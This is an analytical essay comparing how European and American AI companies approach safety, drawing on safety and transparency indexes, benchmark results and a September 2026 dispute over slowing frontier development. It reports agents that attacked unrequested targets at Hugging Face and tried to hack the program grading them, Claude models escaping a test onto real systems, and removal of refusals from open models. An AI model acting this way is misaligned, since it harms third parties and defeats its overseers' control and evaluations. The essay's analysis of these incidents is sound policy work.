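# AI safety at European and American AI companies: culture, investors and the EU AI Act

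## What is being compared, and what does "safety" mean here?

Many investors and commentators believe that European artificial intelligence startups care more about safety than American ones. Atomico (2025), a European venture capital firm and so an interested party, argued that strict privacy law, and more recently AI law, had prepared European founders to build for demanding fields such as healthcare, finance and energy. *Trustworthy AI and the EU AI Act Market Analysis*, on the website of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), goes further, claiming that early experience with the European Union's AI Act positions European firms as "global suppliers of choice for responsible, transparent, and secure AI solutions".

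The usual explanations for European caution are culture, venture capital and regulation. Europeans, including founders, may distrust new technology more than Americans do. European investors may prefer modest, predictable products, which puts less pressure on founders to ship something risky. European firms may also have learned to be careful because the EU regulates AI, while the United States mostly does not. Dennis, writing for the startup site TechRound, connects culture and investment, suggesting that public worry about jobs, deepfakes and election interference may lead investors to favour "incremental applications over ambitious innovation". Dennis meant this as a warning to startups seeking funding, but the same caution could be praised as responsibility. Neither reading shows that the products are safer, since companies funded this way may make nothing dangerous enough to require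 much care.

### Three meanings of one word

Much of the disagreement comes from how "safety" is defined. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*, a think-tank briefing, counts as AI safety problems the unauthorised collection of personal data, hiring systems that penalise résumés containing the word "women", and pathogens engineered with AI. With a definition that wide, almost any company can find something to support a claim that it is safe. At least three kinds of work need separate names.

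Frontier safety is work to prevent catastrophic misuse of the most capable models, or loss of human control over them. For example, a developer might test before release whether a new model can break into computer networks unaided, and restrict who may use it if it can. Governments already treat such abilities as a security matter. Kaufmann (2026), in *Europe races to close AI gap with the US*, reported that the American company Anthropic announced in mid-June 2026 that the US government had ordered it to deny foreign users access to its top models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both models had a reputation for finding software vulnerabilities. A company without models this capable has far less frontier safety work to do.

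Safeguards are the refusals, filters and monitoring that stop a released model or product from doing harmful things. For example, *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026), from the German company Black Forest Labs, introduced an image generator whose trained parameters anyone can download. According to movetheneedle.news' *Black Forest Labs widens access to AI image generation* (2026), the company says it filtered the training data, gave the model targeted safety training and commissioned an outside firm, Cinder, to evaluate it. The harm at issue is usually a faked sexual picture of a real person, or of a child. In a speech printed in Black Forest Labs' *Our co-founder and CEO urges G7 leaders to back open innovation* (2026), Robin Rombach said that the company's latest open models had shown over ten times fewer vulnerabilities of this sort than the open models of "other Big Tech firms". Rombach named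 no rival and described no test, so the figure is better evidence that the company works on this problem than that it outperforms its rivals.

Trustworthiness is the European policy term, and it covers privacy, transparency, fairness, reliability and human oversight. A ministry, for example, might run a language model on its own servers, cut off from the internet, so that no citizen's file leaves the building and an auditor can check what the system did. Cohere, a Canadian company with growing German ties, sells to customers of this kind. Its software can run in fully isolated environments, which Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Schwarz-Gruppe investiert groß in KI-Start-up Cohere* calls a central selling point in heavily regulated industries. Lennart Kuhn of DFKI told Kaufmann that a European provider could build an advantage in data sovereignty, regulatory compliance, transparency and control over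 infrastructure. Much of this is now called "sovereign AI", meaning that the customer keeps control of the data and does not depend on a foreign supplier. Sovereignty overlaps with privacy and transparency but not with fairness, because running a model on a ministry's own servers does not by itself make it less biased.

A firm can do well on one of these and badly on another. In its funding announcement, *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, the French company Mistral promises that data will stay inside the customer's organisation and that the customer can fully control and audit its systems. Those are real merits in terms of trustworthiness, but Mistral scored lowest of nine companies in the Summer 2026 safety index of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI. Conversely, a laboratory could test whether every model helps with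 bioweapons and still sell one that marks down women's job applications.

A single design choice can bring both benefits and risks. A company that downloads an open-weight model can keep its data in-house, adapt the model to its needs and keep using it whatever the supplier does. But someone else can download the same model and train it to stop refusing harmful requests. Rombach conceded to the G7 leaders that people can modify open models to produce unlawful and deeply harmful content, and that developers find it difficult to withdraw a model after release.

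Counting how often people say "safety" doesn't help either, and a comparison based on mission statements would miss that American officials gave up the word faster than the work. In March 2025, as the German Marshall Fund recounts, the US standards agency NIST told its partner scientists to remove "AI safety" from the skills it expected of members, and in June the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The federal government's AI Action Plan nevertheless directs the renamed centre to evaluate frontier systems for national security risks.

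### The firms

The simplest way to classify a firm as European or American is by where it has its headquarters, but its owners and customers are often elsewhere.

Mistral, based in Paris, is Europe's leading developer of large language models. It releases open-weight models, runs computing infrastructure and sells AI products to companies such as Airbus and HSBC. In September 2026 it raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Samsung Electronics of South Korea led the round, and the Scaleup Europe Fund was one of the co-leads. *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) identifies the fund as the European Commission's. Other backers include the Dutch chip-machine maker ASML, the French state investment bank Bpifrance, and the American companies Nvidia and Andreessen Horowitz.

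Aleph Alpha, of Heidelberg, makes small language models for companies and government agencies. Its newest, Kolibri, is for public administration and industry, according to the German news report *Aleph Alpha* (2026). Aleph Alpha signed a merger agreement with Cohere on 16 September 2026, subject to regulators' approval, according to *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal* (Deutscher, 2026). The combined company will keep Cohere's name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin. The Ostfriesen-Zeitung report describes the deal as effectively a takeover by Cohere. The Schwarz Group, the German retailer behind Lidl and an Aleph Alpha shareholder, leads Cohere's current funding round. The Canadian government and Nvidia are also investing in the round, according to *‘Frontier fatalism’* (Dina, 2026). Aleph Alpha's conduct in 2025 belongs on the European side of any comparison,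 but the merged company's conduct will be harder to assign.

Black Forest Labs, which has about 100 people in Freiburg and San Francisco, makes the FLUX family of image and video models. Its team helped create Stable Diffusion, one of the first widely used image generators. American investors led its funding rounds, the latest of which valued it at $3.25 billion in December 2025. Most people use its models through other companies' products, including those of Adobe, Canva, Meta and Microsoft. In 2024, FLUX was also used in Grok, the chatbot of the American company xAI, where it generated many surreal and sometimes controversial pictures. It is not obvious whether those pictures should count for or against European safeguards, since a German company supplied the model and an American one ran the service.

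DeepL, based in Cologne, sells machine translation. Tech.eu's *DeepL boss* (2026) reported in September that the company remains private under its founder and chief executive, Jarek Kutylowski. After painful job cuts, it has turned further towards business customers, according to the news agency dpa's *Übersetzen mit eigenem Tonfall* (2026). For a translation company, safety mostly means keeping a client's contracts confidential and translating them accurately.

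The American companies are larger and closer to the frontier. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, are both based in San Francisco and sell general-purpose models to consumers and businesses. Google, part of the listed company Alphabet, develops the Gemini models. Meta, also listed, owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and builds AI into all of them. Elon Musk founded xAI, which his rocket company SpaceX bought in February 2026.

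Almost none of these ten or so companies resemble an ordinary AI startup. *European AI Competitiveness Beyond Frontier Models*, a study by the European think tank interface, sorted 24,468 active AI startups by headquarters. Roughly three in ten of those in the EU, the UK and the United States make general business software, and another 14 or 15 per cent work in healthcare and life sciences. Only 5 per cent of the whole set focus on consumers, though interface warns that its data lean towards venture-backed firms with business customers. A hospital-software startup in Lyon and one in Ohio have much the same safety problems, nearly all of which concern trustworthiness. Any difference between the Lyon startup and OpenAI will come more from their products than from their locations.

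European and American AI startups differ somewhat in what they build. Manufacturing and supply chains are the third-largest market for AI startups in the EU but the eighth-largest in the United States, where research and development tools rank third. A founder who sells to factories will talk about reliability whatever the local culture, and that alone could make European startups sound more careful.

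### Google DeepMind and the borders of Europe

Google DeepMind is hard to classify as European or American. Its founders started DeepMind in London in 2010, Google bought it in 2014, and in 2023 Google merged it with its own Brain research team. It still has its headquarters in London and it develops Gemini, but its owner is in California. It also does a great deal of frontier safety research. Counting it as European gives Europe one of the world's main centres for such work, while counting it as American, by ownership, makes Mistral the leading European lab, with the low index score already mentioned. Either choice is reasonable, but a comparison needs to state which one it makes because the choice can change the conclusion.

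A second difficulty is that "Europe" has several legal systems. The UK left the EU in 2020 and Switzerland never joined, so the AI Act is not domestic law in either country, although it applies to British and Swiss companies when they sell in the EU. Axios' *Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom* (2026) treats the EU and British approaches to model testing as separate, and interface counts the EU, the UK and Switzerland separately. Their industries also differ. Healthcare and life sciences is the largest market for Swiss AI startups, at 21 per cent, but a distant second in the EU and the UK.

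The borders also help tell the explanations apart. If the AI Act makes firms careful, a startup in Paris should behave differently from one in London that sells only in the UK. If the cause is instead a caution shared across Europe, the two should behave alike.

### Two legal systems

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, is a single law for all 27 member states. It bans a few uses of AI, places heavier duties on uses it classes as high-risk, such as software for screening job applicants, and has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and go into many products. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the makers of those models. DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) noted that observers had until recently regarded the EU as the gold standard for AI rulemaking. For comparing firms,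 the Act's most important feature is that it applies based on where a model is sold, not where its maker is based. A company that develops a model and places it on the EU market, which the Act calls the provider, has the same duties for the same kind of model whether it is in Paris, like Mistral, or San Francisco, like OpenAI.

At the beginning of December 2026, the United States still had no single federal AI statute, but other laws cover some AI harms and risks. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, and New York's RAISE Act is nearly identical, according to the German Marshall Fund. Congress has passed narrower laws, such as the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including deepfakes, without their consent. People harmed by a product can sue its maker under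 ordinary liability law, and federal agencies can use existing powers, such as the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair or deceptive business practices. It is uncertain how long the state laws will last. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order against state AI laws that conflict with federal policy and set up a task force to challenge them, although many lawyers doubt that a president can override state law without Congress. The German Marshall Fund's *Making AI—and Making It Work for All* reports that many federal lawmakers in the president's party favour overriding the states, while many of the party's state lawmakers oppose it.

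## Do European AI firms put more weight on safety?

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the most detailed public comparison of AI companies' safety work. Its summer edition, published in July, covers nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral, and the Chinese companies Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. Mistral had no grade in the previous edition.

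The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, news reports, public test results and a questionnaire. They sorted it into 37 indicators across six domains and gave it to seven outside experts on AI and its governance. Each expert gave the companies letter grades in the domains closest to their own field, and could decide which indicators mattered most. The institute then converted the grades to numbers on the US grade-point scale, from 4 for an A to 0 for an F, and averaged them within each domain and then across all six.

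| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
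| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Z.ai scored 0.88, Alibaba Cloud 0.87 and DeepSeek 0.47, so Mistral came last.

On these numbers, European firms appear to care far less about safety than American ones. The five American-owned companies average 1.78, against Mistral's 0.33. But the size of the gap depends heavily on how Google DeepMind is classified. Counting it as European because of its London headquarters lowers the American average to 1.73 and raises the European average to 1.17, which shrinks the gap from 1.45 points to 0.56.

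Both gaps are smaller than the 2.01 points between Anthropic (2.66) and xAI (0.65), so a judgment of American AI based on one company would depend heavily on which company was chosen. Judging Europe from Mistral alone is no more reliable, and adding DeepMind gives an average of two companies that have very little in common. Mistral's score does show that a European headquarters isn't enough to make an AI developer careful, but it can't show what European developers are usually like.

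### Why Mistral came last

For most of the indicators, the institute's staff found nothing from Mistral to show the reviewers. The difference is clearest in risk assessment, which covers the tests a company runs on its best model before release.

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.7, for example, Anthropic had nine biology experts and two chemistry experts test whether the model could help someone make a known biological or chemical weapon. It also tested versions trained without the usual refusals, since a refusal can hide what a model can do. Anthropic concluded that the model needed at least the protection it already reserved for its riskier models. Meta assessed Muse Spark in a similar way and decided that it would be "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons without safeguards, and "moderate or lower" with them. Even xAI, which came seventh, published results on biology, hacking and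 deception for Grok 4.1.

For Mistral Large 3, the Future of Life Institute found no published tests for any of these dangers. It also found no mention of outside experts testing the model before release, and no programme that pays people to report ways around the model's safeguards.

Mistral had not published a safety framework either, while all five American-owned companies had. Mistral had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Signatories are supposed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain how they would check whether a model had crossed one. One reviewer dismissed such commitments as "generic", and Mistral received very little credit for them.

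The institute also counted research papers on preventing extreme risks that companies published from 2023 to May 2026. Anthropic had 46, Google DeepMind 40, OpenAI 28 and Meta 9, while Mistral and xAI had none. The count leaves out work on hallucinations, the false statements that language models make up, so a company could do a good deal of research on reliability and still score zero. A bank or ministry buying a model may care more about hallucinations than about bioweapons. Mistral is also much smaller than Google or Meta. But a small team can write a framework, so neither Mistral's size nor the limits of the count explain why it had none.

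There are three serious objections to reading much into the grade.

Mistral didn't answer the institute's questionnaire. The index relies on what companies disclose, and the institute concedes that it has trouble distinguishing poor transparency from poor practice. Each of the five companies that replied outscored every company that didn't, though Z.ai beat Alibaba Cloud by only 0.01. Answering might have helped Mistral on topics that companies seldom publish information about, such as how staff can report concerns or what happens when a company uses a new model internally. Mistral would still have lacked a published framework, and its model's test results would have been the same.

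Another objection is that the grades reflect the graders' own priorities. The institute campaigns on extreme risks and chose the panel, which includes researchers known for warning about them. David Krueger, for example, initiated a well-known public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Half of the overall score comes from three of the six domains (risk assessment, safety frameworks and existential safety), which mostly concern frontier safety. One of the indicators for information sharing is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

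This is a good reason not to treat the index as a measure of trustworthiness, but giving less weight to existential risk would still leave Mistral last or joint last, because its letter grade is the lowest or joint lowest in every domain. Without the three frontier domains, Mistral has two Fs and a D-, while xAI has two Fs and a D.

The best defence of Mistral is that its models are less capable than those of the leading American companies, so it has less to test for. The institute chose companies mainly for the strength of their models but also wanted at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia, so it may have included Mistral partly because it is European. DeepSeek is in some ways a fairer comparison, since it had no model in the top ten when the institute chose its companies and it also lets anyone download its best models. Its score of 0.47 is close to Mistral's. The index may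 therefore show more about developers whose models trail the leading ones than about Europe.

I think that defence is only partly convincing, because a developer has to test a model to know that it isn't dangerous. Testing matters more for a company like Mistral, which can't recall an open-weight model after release.

The American companies lead, but their record still isn't good. No company got better than a D+ for existential safety. None had run a controlled trial on its current flagship model to measure how much it helps people do harm, and none had published an independent check of its own tests for dangerous capabilities. The reviewers also marked down several of the leaders for weakening earlier pledges to pause development.

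### How the models behave

Frameworks and test reports show how a company works, but a company could write excellent ones and still sell a model that complies with any request. The index therefore includes results from four public collections of tests, none run by the companies being graded. It had no results for Meta's model.

| Test collection | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | Grok 4.3 (xAI) | Mistral Large 3 |
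|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety (higher is better) | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| AIR-Bench (higher is better) | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| TrustLLM (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Center for AI Safety dashboard (lower is better) | 34.8 | 42.3 | 57.7 | 47.1 | 69.3 |

Mistral's model did worst on all four, but some of these gaps mean more than others.

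HELM Safety, from Stanford University, averages five tests. On HarmBench, which measures how well a model resists attempts to talk it out of its safeguards, Mistral scored 0.47 and the four American-owned models scored between 0.87 and 0.99, a large difference in safety in the ordinary sense. On XSTest, which tests whether a model can be both helpful and harmless, Mistral scored 0.94, the same as Claude and GPT-5.5 and well above Gemini's 0.75.

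HELM's published averages, 0.87 for Gemini and 0.67 for Mistral, exaggerate the gap between the two because Gemini's leaves out one of the five tests. That test, BBQ, uses multiple-choice questions to look for social bias. Gemini scored 0.00 on it and Mistral scored 0.14. Guessing at random among the three possible answers would score about 0.33, so both models were probably answering in a form that the scoring program didn't recognise. With BBQ included for both, Gemini averages 0.70 and Mistral 0.67. Without it, they average 0.87 and 0.81. Either way, Mistral is slightly behind Google and well behind Anthropic and OpenAI.

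The result is clearer on AIR-Bench, a set of 5,694 requests that a model ought to refuse, covering 314 kinds of risk drawn from government regulations and companies' own policies. Mistral's model was the only one in the index from the EU, which has the most extensive AI law. It scored 0.40, while every other model scored at least 0.77.

Mistral's open releases don't explain this. Z.ai also releases its best models for anyone to download, and its GLM 5.1 had the highest score, 0.94. People can remove a downloaded model's refusals, but the developer chooses whether to train them in.

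TrustLLM is the closest of the four to what Europeans mean by trustworthiness, since it covers truthfulness, fairness, privacy and robustness as well as safety and ethics. Mistral scored 0.51 for truthfulness, behind only Claude's 0.52 and ahead of GPT-5.5, Grok and Gemini. But it scored lowest of the eight models tested on each of the other five qualities. Its privacy score was 0.42, against 0.64 for GPT-5.5, and its fairness score was 0.30, against 0.43 for Gemini. European firms advertise these qualities, so the low scores count against the claim more directly than a missing bioweapons test does.

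The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit concerned with extreme risks, maintains the fourth collection. Mistral's model scored 100, the worst possible, for refusing dangerous questions about viruses. DeepSeek's also scored 100 and Gemini scored 99.5, so this failing isn't especially European. Mistral's model was also the most likely to say things it didn't believe when under pressure, scoring 58.6, compared with 53.8 for Gemini and 9.9 for GPT-5.5. Its confidence was the least reliable guide to whether its answers were right. However, it did slightly less gratuitous harm in text adventure games than Claude or GPT-5.5.

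Mistral could fairly object to some of this. It sells largely to businesses, which can add their own filters, and a security company may want a model that answers questions about hacking. If the customer is meant to add the safeguards, tests of the bare model will make the finished product look more dangerous than it is. That might excuse much of the AIR-Bench score, but not misplaced confidence or a tendency to assert falsehoods, which customers can't easily filter out. And when anyone can download a model, some users won't want to add safeguards.

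### What the companies disclose

A second ranking, by people with different priorities, measures transparency, which matters to trustworthiness. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of how much they reveal. The indicators include where the training data came from, how much energy training used, which risks the company tested for, how it enforces its rules for users, and whether it protects whistleblowers.

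The average score was 40.69. IBM got 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the American image-generation company Midjourney got 14. Mistral, again the only company from the EU, got 18. One European score again establishes little when the American scores are spread over 81 points. American companies did slightly better on average than the rest, but the rest were Mistral, the Israeli company AI21 Labs and two Chinese companies.

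Mistral lost more than two-thirds of its 2024 score of 55. Changes in the index may explain part of the fall. Wan and colleagues rewrote many of the indicators for 2025, and the average across all companies dropped from 58. They also had to collect Mistral's information themselves because, unlike in 2024, it didn't submit a report. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher. But the researchers also collected Anthropic's information themselves, and Anthropic lost only 5 points. OpenAI lost 14 and Meta 29, while Mistral lost 37, the most of any company scored in both years.

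From earlier editions, a reader could reasonably have concluded that European developers were at least as open as American ones. In 2023, Stability AI, the London company that released Stable Diffusion, was one of four developers that scored well above the average. In 2024, Aleph Alpha scored 75, with about half of its points coming from information it had not made public before. Neither was among the 13 companies in the 2025 edition, and Wan and colleagues say that Aleph Alpha had dramatically changed its business model. Europe's apparent decline therefore reflects both a real decline at Mistral and a change in which European companies were included.

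A company's market seems to be a better guide to its openness than its location. The top three companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses, and two of them are American. Business customers may ask harder questions before they buy, or they may just want more paperwork. European startups also sell mostly to businesses, so the same effect could make them look better than they are.

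A company could score high on transparency by publishing details such as its water use and data suppliers, and still sell a model with poor safeguards. But disclosure helps customers who have to explain to an auditor how a system works, and by this measure Mistral offered them much less in 2025 than in 2024.

### The best case for European firms

The strongest evidence in Mistral's favour is its record in real-world use. The Future of Life Institute compiled a list of serious incidents involving each company's products. The American entries include lawsuits against OpenAI and Google by families who allege that chatbots encouraged their relatives to kill themselves. Researchers found that xAI's Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in less than two weeks, including around 23,000 that depicted children. Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used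 its coding tool to try to hack into about thirty organisations.

Mistral's only entry is a theft in which hackers took 450 collections of its code and training data. Mistral said that its core systems and user data were unaffected. The institute's reviewers gave both Mistral and xAI an F for current harms, xAI because of harm that had already happened and Mistral because it did badly on tests.

Mistral has had few incidents, so anyone who cares mainly about people getting hurt might prefer its F to xAI's, but it would be a mistake to credit its safeguards for that record. ChatGPT and Gemini have far more users, including many more teenagers and people in distress, and Grok is built into a social network where its pictures can spread immediately. A company that sells document-processing software to banks has fewer chances to cause a scandal. Incidents per user would be a better measure, but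 the index doesn't report it. The low number of incidents still shows that a firm can reduce harm by choosing its customers as well as its safeguards, and European firms may deserve some credit for choosing less hazardous markets.

European firms might also be expected to do better on privacy. Mistral lets customers host even its best models themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI don't release their most capable models for customers to host, although most of them have released weaker ones. In the index, Mistral's openness counts in its favour on user privacy but against it on protecting safeguards.

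Mistral's low TrustLLM score for privacy doesn't contradict this, because the benchmark measures, among other things, whether a model leaks private information in its answers. A model running on a ministry's own servers could still reveal one citizen's details to another.

The European advantage mostly disappears for people who use Mistral's free chatbot. Mistral trains its models on their conversations by default, as OpenAI and Google do with their own users, and all three make exceptions for business customers. Anthropic used to ask consumers for permission, but since August 2025 it has used their conversations unless they opt out. Google puts hidden marks in its text and images to identify them as AI-made, but the institute found none in Mistral's.

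Other European firms may be more careful than Mistral. Black Forest Labs, for example, says an outside company evaluated its latest image generator, while the institute found no public mention of Mistral using outside testers before a release.

The claim may be most plausible for companies that don't build general-purpose models, such as DeepL. Synthesia, a London company that makes videos with artificial presenters, has to worry about customers making a real person appear to say something without that person's consent. Even if Synthesia prevented this extremely well, the index's reviewers would have no opportunity to notice.

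Promises of trustworthiness don't show that European firms put more weight on it, because American firms make them too. IBM, an American company that also sells to businesses, has the best transparency score on record. Showing a difference would require comparing European and American companies that sell similar products. With two translation companies, for instance, a researcher could plant confidential details in test documents and see whether they turn up elsewhere, count mistranslated legal terms, and check how quickly each company fixes an error that a customer reports. With software for screening job applicants, the researcher could submit the same résumé under men's and women's names.

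Neither index does this or was designed to. Together, the latest editions cover one company based in the EU and none of Europe's ordinary AI startups. Mistral's results are strong evidence against the idea that Europe's leading model developer puts more weight on frontier safety or safeguards than its main American rivals, but they are almost no evidence about the hospital-software company in Lyon.

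## How do the firms themselves describe the danger?

How much safety work a company does depends partly on what it expects to go wrong. A company that publishes no bioweapons tests looks reckless to someone who thinks AI could soon cause a catastrophe, but fairly reasonable to someone who thinks such talk is marketing. In September 2026, American and European AI companies argued publicly about this, and much of the argument was about motives.

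### The dispute of September 2026

On Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) sets out three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access so that they could report incidents and check whether the company kept its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did. Frontier companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

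The middle step runs into competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei therefore asked the US government to mediate the companies' safety talks or to grant a narrow antitrust waiver permitting them. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that the EU abolished individual exemptions of this kind in 2004. An agreement that was legal in the United States might be illegal in Europe, where the same companies sell the same models.

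Within a day, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace its development of frontier AI and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right."

European companies were much less impressed. Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen (2026) gathered their reactions for Reuters in *Europe's AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown*. Mistral accused "some incumbents" of using the moment to push for regulation that would favour them over competitors. Raphael Auphan, chief operating officer of the Swiss privacy-software company Proton, called the American proposals "totally self-serving". Ben Brooks, head of public policy at Black Forest Labs, warned that "arbitrary thresholds" separating big labs from new entrants would discourage open innovation. Daniel Abbou, who heads Germany's AI industry association, thought the debate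 was irrelevant to European firms, which first had to catch up. The French finance minister, Roland Lescure, said he could clearly see the leaders' self-interest in making everyone behind them slow down.

Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, a French-American company whose website hosts open models, took a position between the two camps. He wanted the industry to accelerate but endorsed the proposal to put independent evaluators inside AI companies.

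On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord was milder than what Amodei had asked for. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

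### Why the American labs want more time

Amodei gave two reasons for the call. First, AI has begun to do much of the work of building the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and he fears it could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control the results. Second, in an incident that caused little damage, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that use tools and act on their own) broke into Hugging Face. The agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the program grading their work.

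Amodei wrote that if agents became much better at hacking but no better behaved, a swarm of them might within six to twelve months take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This forecast could prove wrong if developers correct the misbehaviour faster than the hacking improves. But nobody has shown that they will, and a company that waits for a disaster to find out will be too late to prevent it.

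The incident also helps explain why one careful company might not be enough. Hugging Face hadn't built the agents that attacked it, and nothing Anthropic did to its own models would have stopped them. If Anthropic slowed down alone, a less careful rival could overtake it and release a dangerous model. Amodei acknowledged that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

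Amodei thinks that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to show the faults that researchers needed to study. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers now have plenty to examine. He believes that an extra year or two of research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Development would continue in the meantime. Germany's digital affairs ministry replied that stopping AI development was unrealistic, but Amodei hadn't proposed stopping it.

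### What the European firms object to

Kristian Kersting, a professor of AI at the Technical University of Darmstadt, called the American plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. As he understood it, the plan would let a few large companies decide what counts as dangerous and choose the inspectors, and would exempt them from competition law.

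This objection doesn't depend on anyone's bad faith. Anthropic and OpenAI don't release the weights of their best models, so they would naturally think of safety measures that suit closed models. Suppose they agreed that a developer must monitor how people use its model and cut off anyone who misuses it. A closed lab could comply with some extra work, but the developer of an open-weight model couldn't, because it doesn't see what people do with their own copies. The rule might be a good one, but it would still remove a competitor.

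The suspicion is easy to understand from Amodei's essay, which says a coordinated strategy would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Amodei was probably trying to reassure Americans who feared losing to China, but a French minister could read the passage as an admission that the current ranking of companies and countries would stay the same.

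Other Europeans worry more about dependence than about capture. Auphan thought the American companies wanted to keep customers reliant on their services. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, has made this case at greatest length. In July he urged businesses to use open models, warning that closed providers retain data and compete with their own customers. But Stan (2026), in *Mistral CEO*, noted that the pitch "ends at Mistral's door". In October Mensch argued that whoever owns a closed model sets its price, decides what customers may use it for and chooses which versions remain available. By his figures, Europe already pays American cloud and software providers more than €260 billion a year.

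The fear has some basis. When the US government cut foreign users off from Anthropic's top models in June, a European company that had built its business on them would have lost access through no fault of its own. But dependence is a danger to customers and governments, and reducing it would not make a swarm of hostile agents less likely. Europeans also disagree about the remedy. *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Jarek Kutylowski of DeepL shares Mensch's view that Europe needs its own models, while Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and the head of the AI company Legora see more to gain from using frontier AI than from building it.

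### Mensch on negligence and control

Mensch went further on 29 September, the day of the White House accord, when he told the American broadcaster CNBC that the US safety debate had been "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors" (Constantin 2026, *'A cover for the negligence'*). He said that agents with many tools can do things nobody expects, so companies need systems to contain them. He added that Mistral gives its business customers systems for monitoring their agents.

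In July Anthropic described three cases in which Claude models reached the internet during a test and got into an organisation's real systems. In September an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government website without permission. The Hugging Face attack also came from a developer's own agents. In each case a company failed to confine its own system. A chemical company whose plant leaks would normally have to repair the plant before asking the whole industry to produce less, and it isn't obvious why a French competitor should slow down because of another AI company's failure.

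Containment has to improve as models become more capable, because a model that is better at breaking into other people's networks will probably be better at breaking out of its developer's. Monitoring also protects only those who use it. A bank can monitor the agents it runs on a Mistral model, but a criminal who downloads an open-weight model can run it without monitoring.

Mensch has doubted the more dramatic warnings for years. When Mistral released its first model in 2023, critics found that it would give detailed instructions for making a bomb, which its main competitors' models refused to do. "It was not a mistake," Mensch said, according to Sifted, a European startup publication. He compared the model to a programming language, which people can use to write useful software or malware. *Millennial boss of French OpenAI challenger says tech CEOs’ obsession with AI* (Hogg, 2024) reports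 that Mensch called the fascination with AI outsmarting humans "very religious" and said that, as an atheist, he didn't believe in artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking.

His accusation in September repeated an earlier one. By June 2026, three months before Amodei's essay, he was already accusing American competitors of "fear marketing" meant to solidify monopolies, according to franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026).

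Mensch doesn't think AI is harmless, however. The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France* covers his testimony to a French commission of inquiry, where he said that modern models can orchestrate cyberattacks, detect vulnerabilities and suggest ways to exploit them. But his main concern, unlike Amodei's, was that the French army might let Anthropic's Mythos model scan its code and become dependent, almost irreversibly, on an American supplier. He claimed that Mistral's own models or Chinese ones could find the same vulnerabilities.

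That claim weakens the best excuse for Mistral's lack of published tests for dangerous abilities, which is that its models are too weak to need many. If they can find the same vulnerabilities as Mythos, the excuse fails, at least for hacking. It is hard to see how Mistral could be right both that its models are nearly as good as the American ones and that they need much less testing.

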